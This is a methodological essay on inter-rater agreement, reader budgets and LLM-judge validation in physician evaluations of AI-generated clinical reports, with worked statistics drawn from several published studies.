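The radiologists agreed far more often about errors in the short versions than about the risk category of the full reports, yet kappa was three times as high for risk. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was high for the short versions because most had no errors. Chance agreement was lower for risk because the full reports were more evenly divided between the categories.

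### Why MedVAL-Bench reports 0.848 and another study 0.03

Both Aali and colleagues and Phadke and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, but their results are very different. MedVAL-Bench's overall figure was 0.848, while most of those for the Moffitt impressions were close to zero:

| MedVAL-Bench, risk grade | Alpha | Moffitt impressions | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish translations | 0.943 | Conciseness (radiologists) | 0.67 |
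| Medication answers | 0.904 | Completeness (radiologists) | 0.30 |
| Plain-language versions | 0.872 | Extent of harm (oncologists / radiologists) | 0.12 / 0.07 |
| Impressions | 0.861 | Likelihood of harm (oncologists / radiologists) | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Visit notes | 0.830 | Correctness (radiologists) | 0.03 |
| Shortened queries | 0.560 | Usefulness (oncologists) | −0.09 |

The most obvious difference is how widely the texts varied in quality. MedVAL-Bench deliberately mixed safe and dangerous texts, while nearly all the Moffitt impressions were good. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Grades spread evenly over four levels have a variance of 1.25, and an alpha of 0.848 means that about 15 percent of that, or 0.19, comes from disagreement. If the same physicians graded mostly safe texts, where real differences contributed a variance of only 0.10, and disagreed as much as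 before, alpha would fall to 0.10 / 0.29, or 0.34. They would probably disagree less about plainly safe texts, so the real fall might be smaller.

The Moffitt results allow a better test, because the same radiologists graded correctness and conciseness on the same cases, with the same three-point scale and no training. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, two grades drawn at random from the whole set would have an average squared difference of about 1.35 for conciseness but only 0.35 for correctness. Given the two alphas, two radiologists' grades for the same impression had an average squared difference of about 0.45 for conciseness and 0.34 for correctness. The radiologists therefore agreed slightly more closely on correctness, even though its alpha is almost zero. These estimates assume that the three points are equally spaced and that each alpha covers all three versions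 of the impression.

The good alpha for conciseness also comes almost entirely from the independent radiologists' agreement that the generic model's impressions were too long. If they had agreed on nothing else, alpha would have been about 0.65, so the actual 0.67 is little evidence that they agreed on which of the shorter impressions were concise.

Alpha can be high even when the grades have a narrow spread. About one in seven correctness grades was below the maximum, so each radiologist would have marked down about 16 of the 120 impressions that two of them graded. If both had marked down the same 16, alpha would have been close to 1. By chance alone, they would have had about two in common. The alpha of 0.03 means that the overlap was little more than that, so the radiologists did disagree about which impressions contained mistakes.

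Agreement may also depend on the task. Alpha for the shortened queries in MedVAL-Bench was 0.560, although the model had received the same instructions to plant errors. The 15-word limit forces the model to leave out most of a long message, and physicians may differ about which omissions are harmful. But only 15 of these texts had several readers, too few for a firm conclusion. In a sample this small, with two readers and evenly spread grades, two texts that one reader puts at level 1 and the other at level 4 can lower alpha from 1 to about 0.54.

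The number of points on the scale seems less important. When Aali and colleagues reduced the four levels to safe and unsafe, alpha fell only to 0.754. Some of that fall probably occurred because a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 is small on the four-level scale but complete on the two-level one.

The lack of training at Moffitt may also have contributed, but neither study can separate the effect of training from that of the texts. Instructions alone don't guarantee agreement. In a Belgian study, *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians received a manual, a demonstration and a question session before they checked summaries of 30 discharge letters, but Fleiss' kappa for the content questions was only 0.221.

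The physicians in MedVAL-Bench, whose agreement was 0.848, might therefore agree less about a drafting system's ordinary output. Similarly, the impressions from Moffitt contained too few serious errors for the figures to show that radiologists can't recognize one.

### What researchers gain by averaging readers

Averaging several readers' scores reduces the effect of any one reader's strictness or oversight. If r is the reliability of one reader's scores, such as an intraclass correlation, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k readers:

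> R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, provide a good illustration. Six British diabetes specialists and an AI system based on GPT-5.1 answered patients' questions about readings from glucose sensors, with 144 answers from each source. Three of the specialists then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, but nobody graded their own answers. For overall quality, the intraclass correlation was 0.272 for one reader. The formula gives 3 × 0.272 / (1 + 2 × 0.272), or 0.529, for three, exactly what Guo and colleagues reported. It can also be turned around to find how many readers a study would need for a reliability of 0.80:

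| Quality | One reader | Average of three | Readers needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |
| Overall score | 0.272 | 0.529 | 11 |
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |

Few studies could pay 42 specialists to grade every answer. For clinical accuracy, a clearer question or more varied answers would probably help more than extra readers.

Even the correlation of 0.272 overstates how well the specialists agreed about individual answers. They gave the AI answers an average of 4.37 and the clinicians' answers 3.58, and this gap between the groups raises the correlation, just as the long impressions did at Moffitt. The correlation for a single reader was 0.154 within the AI answers and 0.045 within the clinicians' answers, so the specialists barely agreed on which of the clinicians' answers were good.

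Guo and colleagues could still compare the two groups quite precisely, because errors in individual grades largely cancel out over 144 answers. They estimated the gap at 0.78 points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.69 to 0.87). But averaging can't remove a bias that the readers share. When the specialists guessed the source of an answer, they were right 87.5 percent of the time, so a shared attitude toward AI could have affected the gap.

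### Agreement of one reader or of the average

Because averaging raises the intraclass correlation so much, a paper has to state whether its figure describes one reader or the average of all of them. Deschepper's clinicians each answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout and 33 about content for every summary. The median kappa between two clinicians was 0.36, but the intraclass correlation was 0.945. Deschepper attributes this difference partly to the large share of "yes" answers, which can lower kappa.

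The high figures almost certainly describe the reliability of the 31 clinicians' average rating. The Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates that reliability from the agreement between single readers, gives 0.946 for r = 0.36 and 31 readers. For the content questions alone, Fleiss' kappa for whether an item was correct was 0.240. The formula converts this to 0.907, and Deschepper reports 0.908. A lopsided share of "yes" answers is a poor explanation for the gap between the high figures and kappa, because it would also lower a single reader's intraclass correlation, which is nearly the same as kappa for yes-or-no data.

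Deschepper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.776 for the overall rating of each summary and concludes that the clinicians had similar general impressions. If this figure also applies to the average of 31 readers' ratings, the coefficient for a single reader is only about 0.10. A hospital that asked one or two of these clinicians to rate a summary would then learn very little about what the others thought.

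The usual verbal labels for agreement add to the confusion. Deschepper calls the kappa of 0.36 "moderate" in the abstract but describes it as generally low agreement in the results section. The coefficient's value, its type and the spread of the grades are more informative than any such label.

### How seldom radiologists mark the same error

Readers who give a report the same grade may have found different errors in it, a more basic problem that coefficients can hide. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) studied this in detail in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, which tested MAIRA-X, a system developed by Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists took part, and three of them checked the AI report and the original report for each of 561 X-ray studies without knowing which was which. They corrected faulty sentences, added missing ones and ignored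 style.

Agreement on the overall grade was moderate. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly several readers rank a set of texts on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.44. On individual errors, the radiologists agreed much less:

| Errors marked by | Original reports | AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 258 (85.4%) | 295 (79.9%) |
| Two radiologists | 35 (11.6%) | 65 (17.6%) |
| All three | 9 (3.0%) | 9 (2.4%) |

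Sharma and colleagues counted two radiologists as agreeing if they changed the same sentence, even if their corrections differed. In one case, two radiologists rejected an AI report's description of where a catheter ended. One wrote that the tip was in a vein in the upper chest, and the other that it was in a vein in the neck. The third radiologist accepted the report without changes.

The same counts fit two very different explanations. One is that every marked error was real but hard to spot, so that each radiologist had a 20 percent chance of noticing it. In that case, 79 percent of the errors found would have been found by only one radiologist, almost exactly as in the AI reports. All three would have missed about as many errors as they found between them, so the total would be roughly 750 instead of 369. The other explanation is that only errors marked by at least two radiologists were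 real, in which case the AI reports contained 74.

### Disagreement as noise and as judgment

The first explanation is that disagreement is noise. There is a right answer, but readers miss it because they are tired, hurried or unsure what the question means. If so, more readers, better instructions and a second look would bring the grades closer to the truth. In Deschepper's study, for example, agreement was lowest on medication, partly because the instruction "show temporary medication" was ambiguous. Clinicians interpreted it differently, so they disagreed even about summaries that weren't wrong.

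Phadke and colleagues, by contrast, argue that low agreement "likely reflects legitimate differences in clinical judgment", communication preferences and emphasis, and that a consensus label can hide these differences. Sharma and colleagues similarly attribute much of the disagreement in their study to different thresholds for calling something an error. Residents, for instance, tended to mark more errors as clinically significant than senior radiologists did.

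This view is convincing for preferences. The Moffitt oncologists had an alpha of 0.29 for which impression they preferred, so their nearly even split between the three versions partly reflected agreement that different cases called for different versions. The independent radiologists' alpha for the same question was 0.03, although they clearly disliked the generic impressions as a group. A shared dislike that applies to the whole set does not raise alpha, and the radiologists were otherwise choosing mostly between two versions of similar quality.

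This view is less convincing for correctness. Whether an impression puts a tumor on the wrong side is a matter of fact, so if two radiologists disagree, at least one of them is wrong or they understand "correct" differently. If the view were right, we would also expect the most disagreement about conciseness, which depends heavily on taste, but conciseness had the highest alpha.

Some disagreements come from rules that differ between hospitals or countries. In Guo and colleagues' study, specialists could explain why they marked an answer as unsafe, and 15 of their 23 comments were about who qualifies for a type of diabetes drug under the British health service's weight criteria. A specialist applying another country's rules could reasonably have passed the same answer. Researchers could state on the form which rules apply, since adding readers or respecting differing judgments would not help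 much with these disagreements.

To learn why physicians disagree, researchers can have them grade some of the same texts again weeks later. If physicians often contradict their own earlier grades, much of the disagreement between them is probably noise too. If each physician is consistent but they still differ from one another, they probably have different standards.

### Settling disagreements

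When readers disagree, researchers can get a single label for each text by taking a majority vote, letting the readers discuss the case or asking a senior arbiter. They can also keep all the grades.

**Majority vote** takes little work and counts every reader equally, but it works badly for errors that are hard to see. If each of three readers has an 80 percent chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it 90 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, a majority will catch it 35 percent of the time, which is less often than a single reader would.

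In a case from the Mayo Clinic, one of three radiologists added to the original report that the outline of the heart suggested a tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. The other two found nothing to change. A majority vote would have discarded the warning, but a panel of senior radiologists later confirmed that the original report's omission was critical.

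Counting an error if any reader marks it avoids this problem but raises the number of false alarms. If three readers each independently flag 5 percent of sound reports by mistake, about 14 percent of sound reports will be flagged by at least one reader, and fewer than 1 percent by a majority.

Discussion is most useful for correcting oversights. A radiologist who has missed a faint line on an X-ray may see it at once when a colleague points to it. But a confident or senior physician can also talk the others out of a correct grade. The readers should therefore submit their grades independently before they talk, and the researchers should calculate agreement from those first grades, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the readers would have agreed on their own.

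**A senior arbiter** saves time by reviewing only disputed cases, but the arbiter's own habits then become the standard. Sharma and colleagues used a panel instead. Their three most senior radiologists reexamined every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority. The share of AI reports with a critical error fell from 4.6 to 3.1 percent, and the share of original reports fell from 3.0 to 1.2 percent. Because the original rate fell further, the AI rate rose from about 1.5 times the original rate to 2.6 times. The panel did not check the unmarked reports, so it could only lower the count of critical errors. Its members had also been among the original readers, so they may have ruled on some of their own marks.

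Keeping every physician's grade preserves the most information. If two physicians consider a text safe and one considers it dangerous, a majority vote gives it the same label as a text that all three consider safe. But most automatic measures need a single label to be scored against, so researchers must still choose a rule for combining the grades. If they also publish the individual grades, others can try a different rule.

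The best way to handle a disagreement between readers depends on what it is about. Readers should usually be able to settle a checkable fact, such as a dose or the side of a fracture, by discussing it with the source text or image at hand. If one reader flags a possible danger to the patient, the case should get a second look, even if two others saw nothing wrong. Questions of usefulness, clarity and preference may have no single right answer, so researchers should report how the grades were distributed instead of forcing a consensus.

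## Dividing a budget between readers, reports and repeated grades

With the same number of physician hours, a study that has three physicians grade every report can cover only a third as many reports as one that collects a single grade for each. Researchers have to divide those hours between more readers, more reports and repeated grades of the same report, and the best division depends on what they want to find out.

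### Reading time and its price

In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of AI-written summaries. The five junior physicians took a median of 10.9 minutes per evaluation and the two senior ones 9.8, including the time to read the patient's notes. The published quartiles suggest an average of about 12 minutes, or about 156 hours in all. An estimate based on the medians, at roughly 10 minutes each, gives about 130 hours, which is probably too low because a few very slow evaluations pull the average above the median.

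Researchers can start from ordinary wages to estimate what physicians' hours will cost. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives average wages for internists and radiologists. Companies that hire doctors to assess AI output also advertise what they pay, as in Outlier's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026), CareerBuilder's *Radiologist* and Mercor's *Interventional Radiologist*.

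| Reader | Hourly rate | Cost of 130 hours |
|---|---|---|
| General internist, average US wage | $128 | $16,700 |
| Radiologist, average US wage | $183 | $23,800 |
| Radiologist, Outlier advertisement | Up to $120 | Up to $15,600 |
| Imaging specialist, CareerBuilder listing | $125–140 | $16,300–18,200 |
| Radiology expert, Mercor advertisement | $180–400 | $23,400–52,000 |

Readers hired at the lower rates may have less experience. Outlier accepts people who are still in medical school if they have worked in radiology, whereas the CareerBuilder listing requires board certification or an equivalent. Many readers in published studies are co-authors who may not be paid, but the work still takes time away from their clinical work or research.

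Physicians probably spend most of their time reading the source notes. The notes behind each summary had a median length of about 3,000 words and the summaries about 330, so a physician who finished in 11 minutes covered roughly 300 words a minute while also filling in the form. Most adults read more slowly, which suggests that the physicians skimmed. Once a physician has read the notes, grading a second summary of them takes little extra time. If reading the notes takes 8 of the 10 minutes needed to grade one summary, a physician can grade two summaries of the same patient in 12 minutes instead of 20.

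Short radiology reports take less time each, but a study can need thousands of readings. The three readers in Seoul graded six reports on each of 478 X-rays, for a total of 8,604 readings. At one minute each, those would take about 143 hours. Timing each reader on a few practice reports is the safest way to avoid running out of money partway through.

### What another reader, report or grade adds

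Many studies report a mean grade. Suppose that R readers share the work equally, and that each of N reports receives K grades. The uncertainty of the mean then has three parts:

> Variance of the mean = reader variance / R + report variance / N + residual variance / (N × K)

Reader variance measures how much physicians differ in how harshly they grade overall, and report variance measures how much the reports differ in quality. Residual variance covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention or one reader's dislike of a particular phrase. The standard error is the square root of the total. With enough readers, the mean plus or minus two standard errors is roughly a 95 percent confidence interval.

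As an illustration, take variances of 0.05 for readers, 0.30 for reports and 0.70 for the residual. A single reader's intraclass correlation would then be 0.30 / 1.05, or 0.29, close to the 0.27 for the overall quality of the diabetes answers in the previous section. A budget of 720 grades, or 120 hours at 10 minutes each, could go in several ways:

| Readers | Reports | Grades per report | Reader part | Report part | Residual part | Standard error |
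|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 720 | 1 | 0.0167 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.134 |
| 12 | 720 | 1 | 0.0042 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.075 |
| 12 | 240 | 3 | 0.0042 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 0.080 |
| 12 | 60 | 12 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0010 | 0.101 |

With three readers, nearly all the uncertainty comes from which three physicians happened to take part. Ten times as many reports would lower the standard error only from 0.134 to 0.130. Dividing the same 720 reports among 12 readers lowers it to 0.075 without extra grading. Training the nine additional readers for two hours each adds only 18 hours to the 120.

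Repeated grades help less. Grading each of 240 reports three times still gives 720 grades, so the residual part is unchanged, but the smaller set of reports represents the system's output less well.

These figures assume equal workloads. If one of the 12 readers grades half the reports and the others share the rest, the standard error rises from 0.075 to 0.123, almost as high as with three readers. This can easily happen on a platform where fast readers take as many reports as they like, so the software should cap each reader's share.

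### Comparing two sources with the same readers

When each reader grades equal numbers of AI and human reports, how harshly that reader grades overall cancels out of the comparison. If separate panels grade the two kinds of report, a difference in the panels' severity could be mistaken for a difference in report quality.

With the variances above and 360 grades for each source, the difference between the sources has a standard error of 0.149 if two separate panels of six readers each grade one source, and 0.075 if all 12 readers grade both. The standard error falls further if both sources describe the same patients, since some patients are harder to report on than others.

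However, comparing two sources cancels only a reader's general severity, not a dislike of one source. One of the Seoul readers, for example, consistently gave MedGemma's long lists lower marks for clarity. Suppose the gap between the two sources differs from reader to reader with a variance of 0.02. The standard error is then 0.111 with three readers and 0.085 with 12. A comparison therefore still needs more than a handful of readers, though the number of readers matters less than it does for a single mean.

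*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of assigning machine translations to graders. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 English documents, produced by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese, with three translators per document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these grades, and measured how often a second study put systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Rankings were much more stable when one translator graded all the versions of a document than when versions were assigned freely. For German, this roughly doubled the chance that a second study would confirm the first. In a clinical study, this arrangement also saves time, because a physician can read the notes once and then grade every version of the report.

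Riley and colleagues also tried to adjust for differences in translators' severity after scoring, by subtracting each translator's average score and dividing by the spread of their scores. This helped most when the workload was uneven or different translators had scored the versions of a document. It is poorly suited to a safety study because rescaled scores no longer show how many reports a physician would accept.

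### Why 1,434 grades are not 1,434 independent results

Lim and colleagues had three readers grade the original report on each of 478 X-rays, which produced 1,434 grades. If a report misses an obvious pneumonia, all three readers will probably mark it down. The second and third grades confirm that the report is bad but add little information about how often other patients get bad reports.

Readers found an unacceptable significant miss in the original reports in 13.9 percent of grades. Treating the grades as independent gives this figure a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. If the three readers had always agreed, the study would have contained only 478 separate results, and the margin would have been 3.1 points. Readers agree only partly, so the uncertainty from sampling patients lies between these values, and the choice of readers adds further uncertainty.

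A mixed model handles both kinds of repetition. Lim and colleagues' model included a difficulty for each case and a severity for each reader, and estimated the differences between the six sources after adjusting for both. But it treated each reader as equally strict with every source. If some readers particularly disliked MedGemma's style, the model would have understated the uncertainty of that comparison. MedGemma's higher rate of unacceptable misses had a p-value of 0.02 (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference), so a modest correction could have made the difference nonsignificant.

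Multireader methods from device trials, such as the Obuchowski–Rockette method, treat the readers and the patients as samples from larger groups and estimate how much the gap between two sources of reports varies from reader to reader. Suppose three readers find dangerous errors more often in AI reports than in human ones, by 2, 8 and 14 percentage points. The average gap is 8 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval for physicians in general runs from about −7 to 23, even before allowing for the sampling of patients. If 12 readers had the same average gap and their gaps varied as much, the interval would run from about 4 to 12. An analysis that treats the three readers as the only ones of interest gives a narrower interval, but its result applies only to those three people.

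Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of tracking who gave each grade. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, to simulate comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when it tracked them. In a set of social media comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, tracking identities raised the smallest budget that gave a significant result for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. These raters were not physicians, but the same problem arises in any study where each person grades many texts, which is another reason to store the reader's code with every grade.

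### The limit for rare harm

A study can estimate the average grade well and still reveal little about rare harmful texts. Suppose readers find no harmful texts among 200. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance falls to about 5 percent when p is 1.5 percent, so rates up to about 1.5 percent remain plausible. At that rate, a hospital that produces 20,000 summaries a year would have about 300 harmful ones.

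A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. If none of N texts is harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful texts is about 3/N. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 texts with no harmful ones. At 10 minutes each, that is 500 hours, or $64,000 at internists' wages.

Grading the same 200 texts three times helps little. If one reader notices 80 percent of harmful texts and finds none in the 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.9 percent (1.5 / 0.8). Three independent readers would together notice 99 percent of harmful texts, so finding none would lower the limit to 1.5 percent. Using the same 600 grades on 600 different texts, with one reader per text, would lower it to 0.6 percent if no harmful texts were found.

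Showing that one system is safer than another takes still more texts. A study needs about 2,300 texts from each system to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. Grading them all at 10 minutes per text would cost nearly $100,000 in internists' wages. Few reader studies are that large, so "no significant difference in harm" usually means that the study was too small to find one. An enriched sample, weighted back to the ordinary mix of patients, can reduce the cost.

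### One grade per text or several

Riley and colleagues also found that, with a fixed number of grades, grading a full set of documents once always ranked the translation systems more stably than grading half as many twice. The variance formula predicts this, because two grades of the same report share that report's peculiarities.

The result held even though the translators often disagreed about individual documents. For Chinese, the average Kendall's tau between two translators' rankings of the systems was only 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 over all the documents they shared. A study can therefore compare systems reliably even when its labels are unreliable for individual documents.

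*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), by other researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that 1,000 grades or fewer could be enough for a reliable comparison on each of its datasets, for at least one metric. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than 10 grades per item. By this standard, a physician study with 1,000 grades would cover fewer than 100 reports.

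Riley and colleagues compared systems by their average grade, while *Forest vs Tree* compares models by how close they come to human judgments. Its data include comments that people rated as toxic or offensive, where a split opinion may be the right answer, and one grade per item can't show whether opinion is split.

Repeated grades also matter when a study measures the distance between a prediction and the physicians' grade for each report. Suppose an automatic measure predicts every report's true average grade perfectly. With the variances used above, its prediction would still differ from a single physician's grade by 0.69 points on average, because that physician is strict, lenient or inattentive. It would differ from the mean of ten physicians' grades by only 0.22 points. Grading more reports would not remove this error, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out when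 averaged.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that the best design depends on the metric. More ratings per item helped most when they measured how far each model was from the average human rating, but more items helped most when they only counted the items on which one model came closer than the other. A small change in an item's average rating always changes the distance but seldom changes which model is closer.

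Based on such results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend collecting more items to compare a model with the majority vote, and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion. This rule has exceptions, such as the chatbot conversations in the study that tracked the raters' identities. The best design for accuracy against the majority vote used 40 ratings per item for those conversations, but one for the social media comments.

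Grading each AI-written clinical report once suits studies that compare average quality or look for rare harm. Several grades per report are better when each report needs a reliable label, for example to test a model judge, or when researchers want to study disagreement between readers.

Expensive cases can also justify repeated grades. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to prepare each case, because someone has to review a CT scan for the reference standard, and 10 minutes to grade the report. The best number of grades per report is then:

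> K = √[(preparation time / grading time) × (residual variance / report variance)]

With the earlier variances, this is √(3 × 0.70 / 0.30), or 2.6. In 120 hours, a team could prepare 180 cases and grade each once, or prepare 120 and grade each three times. The second plan is slightly more precise.

Most studies can have the advantages of both designs. If 12 readers grade 480 reports once and another 120 twice, they still use 720 grades, and the standard error of the mean rises only from 0.075 to 0.076. The researchers can then also measure agreement between readers. They should choose the 120 at random and not tell the readers which ones they are, because readers may take more care when they expect to be compared with a colleague.

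### Residents first, seniors for difficult cases

A budget buys more grades when the readers are paid less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*, the lowest-paid tenth of US physicians earned less than $76,560 in 2025, or about $37 an hour for full-time work. Residents probably make up much of this group. In the PDSQI-9 study, junior and senior physicians' scores did not differ significantly on 48 summaries, but the sample was small, and similar scores don't prove that both groups noticed the same errors.

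An invented example shows how much different arrangements of readers would cost and how many dangerous summaries they would miss. An AI system has written 1,000 summaries, 50 of them dangerous. A resident takes 11 minutes per summary, catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. A senior physician takes 10 minutes, catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent. Residents cost $37 an hour and seniors $128, and each reader's mistakes are independent of the others'.

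| Arrangement | Cost | Dangerous texts found, of 50 | Safe texts labeled dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors read everything | $21,300 | 45 | 48 |
| Residents read everything | $6,800 | 40 | 95 |
| Residents read everything, seniors reread a random 200 | $11,100 | 41 | 86 |
| Residents read everything, seniors reread what they flagged | $9,700 | 36 | 5 |
| Two residents read everything, seniors settle disagreements | $17,600 | 46 | 18 |

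Sending only flagged texts to seniors removes nearly all the false alarms, but it finds fewer dangerous texts than residents alone. The seniors never see the 10 dangerous texts that the residents passed, and they wrongly clear 4 of the 40 they see. The residents are most likely to pass omissions and errors that take specialist knowledge to recognize. This arrangement suits a study that needs a list of confirmed errors, but it underestimates how often the system writes dangerous texts. The Mayo Clinic panel in the previous section had the same limitation.

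Having seniors settle disagreements looks best in the table, but that result depends on the residents making mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 10 of the dangerous texts contain an error that no resident would recognize, and that every resident catches the other 40. Each resident still catches 80 percent, but the two never disagree about a dangerous text, so the seniors see none of the 10 and the arrangement finds 40 dangerous texts instead of 46. Residents from the same training program may well share such gaps in knowledge.

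Rereading a random 200 texts corrects few labels, since errors in the other 800 remain. It does show how often the residents miss something, which neither of the other two mixed arrangements can do. Researchers can then adjust the estimated rate of dangerous texts, although they still won't know which of the 800 labels are wrong.

A study can combine the methods by giving seniors all the flagged texts and a random sample of unflagged ones, in mixed order and without the residents' grades. A senior who knows that a resident flagged a text may search it harder or defer to the resident. The sample must be fairly large to be informative. In the example, residents leave 865 texts unflagged. If seniors read 100 of those and find nothing dangerous, the 865 could still include about 24 dangerous texts, nearly half of the original 50.

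## Using language models to extend physician labels

Paying internists to read 3,000 summaries costs about $64,000, while a language model can grade them for a tiny fraction of that. Researchers therefore often want a model judge to grade most of the texts and physicians to grade only a sample. The physicians' grades show how far to trust the judge, and researchers can also use them to correct its results.

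### Checking a judge against physicians

Researchers should test a judge on texts that weren't used to train it or write its instructions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had software rewrite a judge's instructions and keep the rewrites that scored best. On the 20 consultations used to choose the final instructions, the judge correctly ranked 5.2 percentage points more pairs of sound and flawed notes with the new instructions than with the original ones. On 47 new consultations, it correctly ranked 2.3 points fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the apparent improvement was probably luck.

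A judge that works on one kind of text can also fail on another. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) trained a model on experts' scores for reports on many types of scan. Its Kendall's tau with the experts was 0.58 on new reports from the same collection, but 0.19 on chest X-ray reports from another collection. Agreement can also drop when the language changes, as it did for most of the judges tested in Kinyarwanda.

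Each criterion needs its own check, because a language-model judge can agree well with physicians overall but poorly on one criterion. Bologna and colleagues found that the judges' counts of false and missing findings followed the radiologists' counts moderately well, with a tau of 0.52 to 0.59. Tau was only 0.26 to 0.47 for wrong locations (such as naming the wrong lung), wrong severity and errors about earlier images.

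The result also has to be compared with how well physicians agree with one another. In the British diabetes study, the reliability of one specialist's overall score was 0.272, so even a judge that gave every answer its true average grade would have a correlation of only √0.272, or 0.52, with a single specialist's scores.

Agreement between judges and physicians should be measured the same way as agreement among physicians. Aali and colleagues suggest that their best judges are about as consistent as physicians, because the judges sorted texts into safe and unsafe with over 80 percent accuracy and the physicians' alpha was 0.754. But accuracy, unlike alpha, is not corrected for chance. The best accuracy, just under 85 percent, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7, slightly below the physicians' alpha.

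### MedVAL's test against a single physician

Aali and colleagues trained GPT-4o as a judge without using physicians' labels. The model wrote clean and deliberately distorted texts, then estimated how distorted each one was. The researchers trained it on the examples where its estimate closely matched the level of distortion requested. Its F1 score across the four risk levels rose from 0.545 to 0.587. When classifying texts as only safe or unsafe, the trained model wrongly flagged 9 percent of safe texts, down from 14 percent, but missed 21 percent of unsafe texts, up from 17 percent.

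The abstract calls this performance "statistically non-inferior to a single human expert". A non-inferiority test checks whether one method could be worse than another by more than a small margin, here 0.05 in F1. For the 90 texts that several physicians had graded, the researchers treated the majority grade as correct. They picked one physician's grade at random for each text and compared the F1 of these grades with the model's.

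The randomly chosen physician had helped to form the majority, which gave that physician an advantage. Suppose every physician is right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and so is the model, and that they all make their mistakes independently. The model is then exactly as good as a physician, but it matches the majority less often:

| Physicians in the majority | One of them matches it | An equally good model matches it |
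|---|---|---|
| 2, when they agree | 100% | 76% |
| 3 | 84% | 74% |
| 5 | 81% | 77% |

Two physicians are the most extreme case because they form a majority only when they agree, and then neither can be counted as wrong. The medication answers and visit notes had two readers each, so this applies to 30 of the 90 texts. Aali and colleagues don't say which grade they used when two readers disagreed.

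All of this worked against the model, which should make its success more impressive but also makes it hard to explain. The only published result is a p-value below 0.001, without the difference in F1 or a confidence interval. If F1 behaves like simple accuracy, and the model and the sampled physician differed on 15 percent of the texts in whether they matched the majority, the standard error would be about 4 points. To reach such a low p-value, the model would have had to beat the physician by about 8 points, although its F1 on all 840 texts was only 0.587. The 90 texts may have been easier, or their majority grades more reliable, but nobody can check this without the missing figures.

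A fairer test would leave out one physician at a time and compare both that physician and the model with the majority of the others. It needs at least four readers per text, because with fewer, at most two would remain, too few to form a useful majority.

### A jury of ten models

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) gave the language model judges a narrower task. For each of 30 hospital patients at Stanford, senior physicians chose three facts that a discharge summary must contain, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. Ten language models then voted on whether each fact appeared in an AI-written summary. Seven physicians answered the same questions about 60 summaries, 30 from each of two AI systems.

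On the first system's summaries, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81, while a single physician's averaged 0.67. The researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other six, so that no physician's own labels counted toward the reference standard. They compared the jury with the majority of all seven, which gave it a slight advantage because a majority of seven is more reliable and can't tie. This advantage was probably only 0.02 or 0.03, too small to explain the gap.

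The second system's results were less convincing. The jury's kappa was 0.75, which was 0.02 above a single physician's, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.15. Grolleau and colleagues had set a margin of 0.10 and also report a p-value below 0.001 for this system. But the lower end of the interval is just beyond the margin, which suggests a p-value closer to 0.03.

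The jury answered only the questions physicians had prepared, so a summary could contain all three facts but leave out an allergy without the jury detecting it. The physicians could also start from facts suggested by a language model, which may have favored facts that models find easily. Preparing the list is still a good use of physicians' time when developers test many versions of the same software, because the same 90 facts can be reused for every version.

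### What judges agree on and what they miss

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. They summarized the agreement between judges and experts in three ways:

| Measure | Studies | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 13 | 0.69 | 0.40–0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.78 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Percentage agreement | 13 | 83% | 66–96% |

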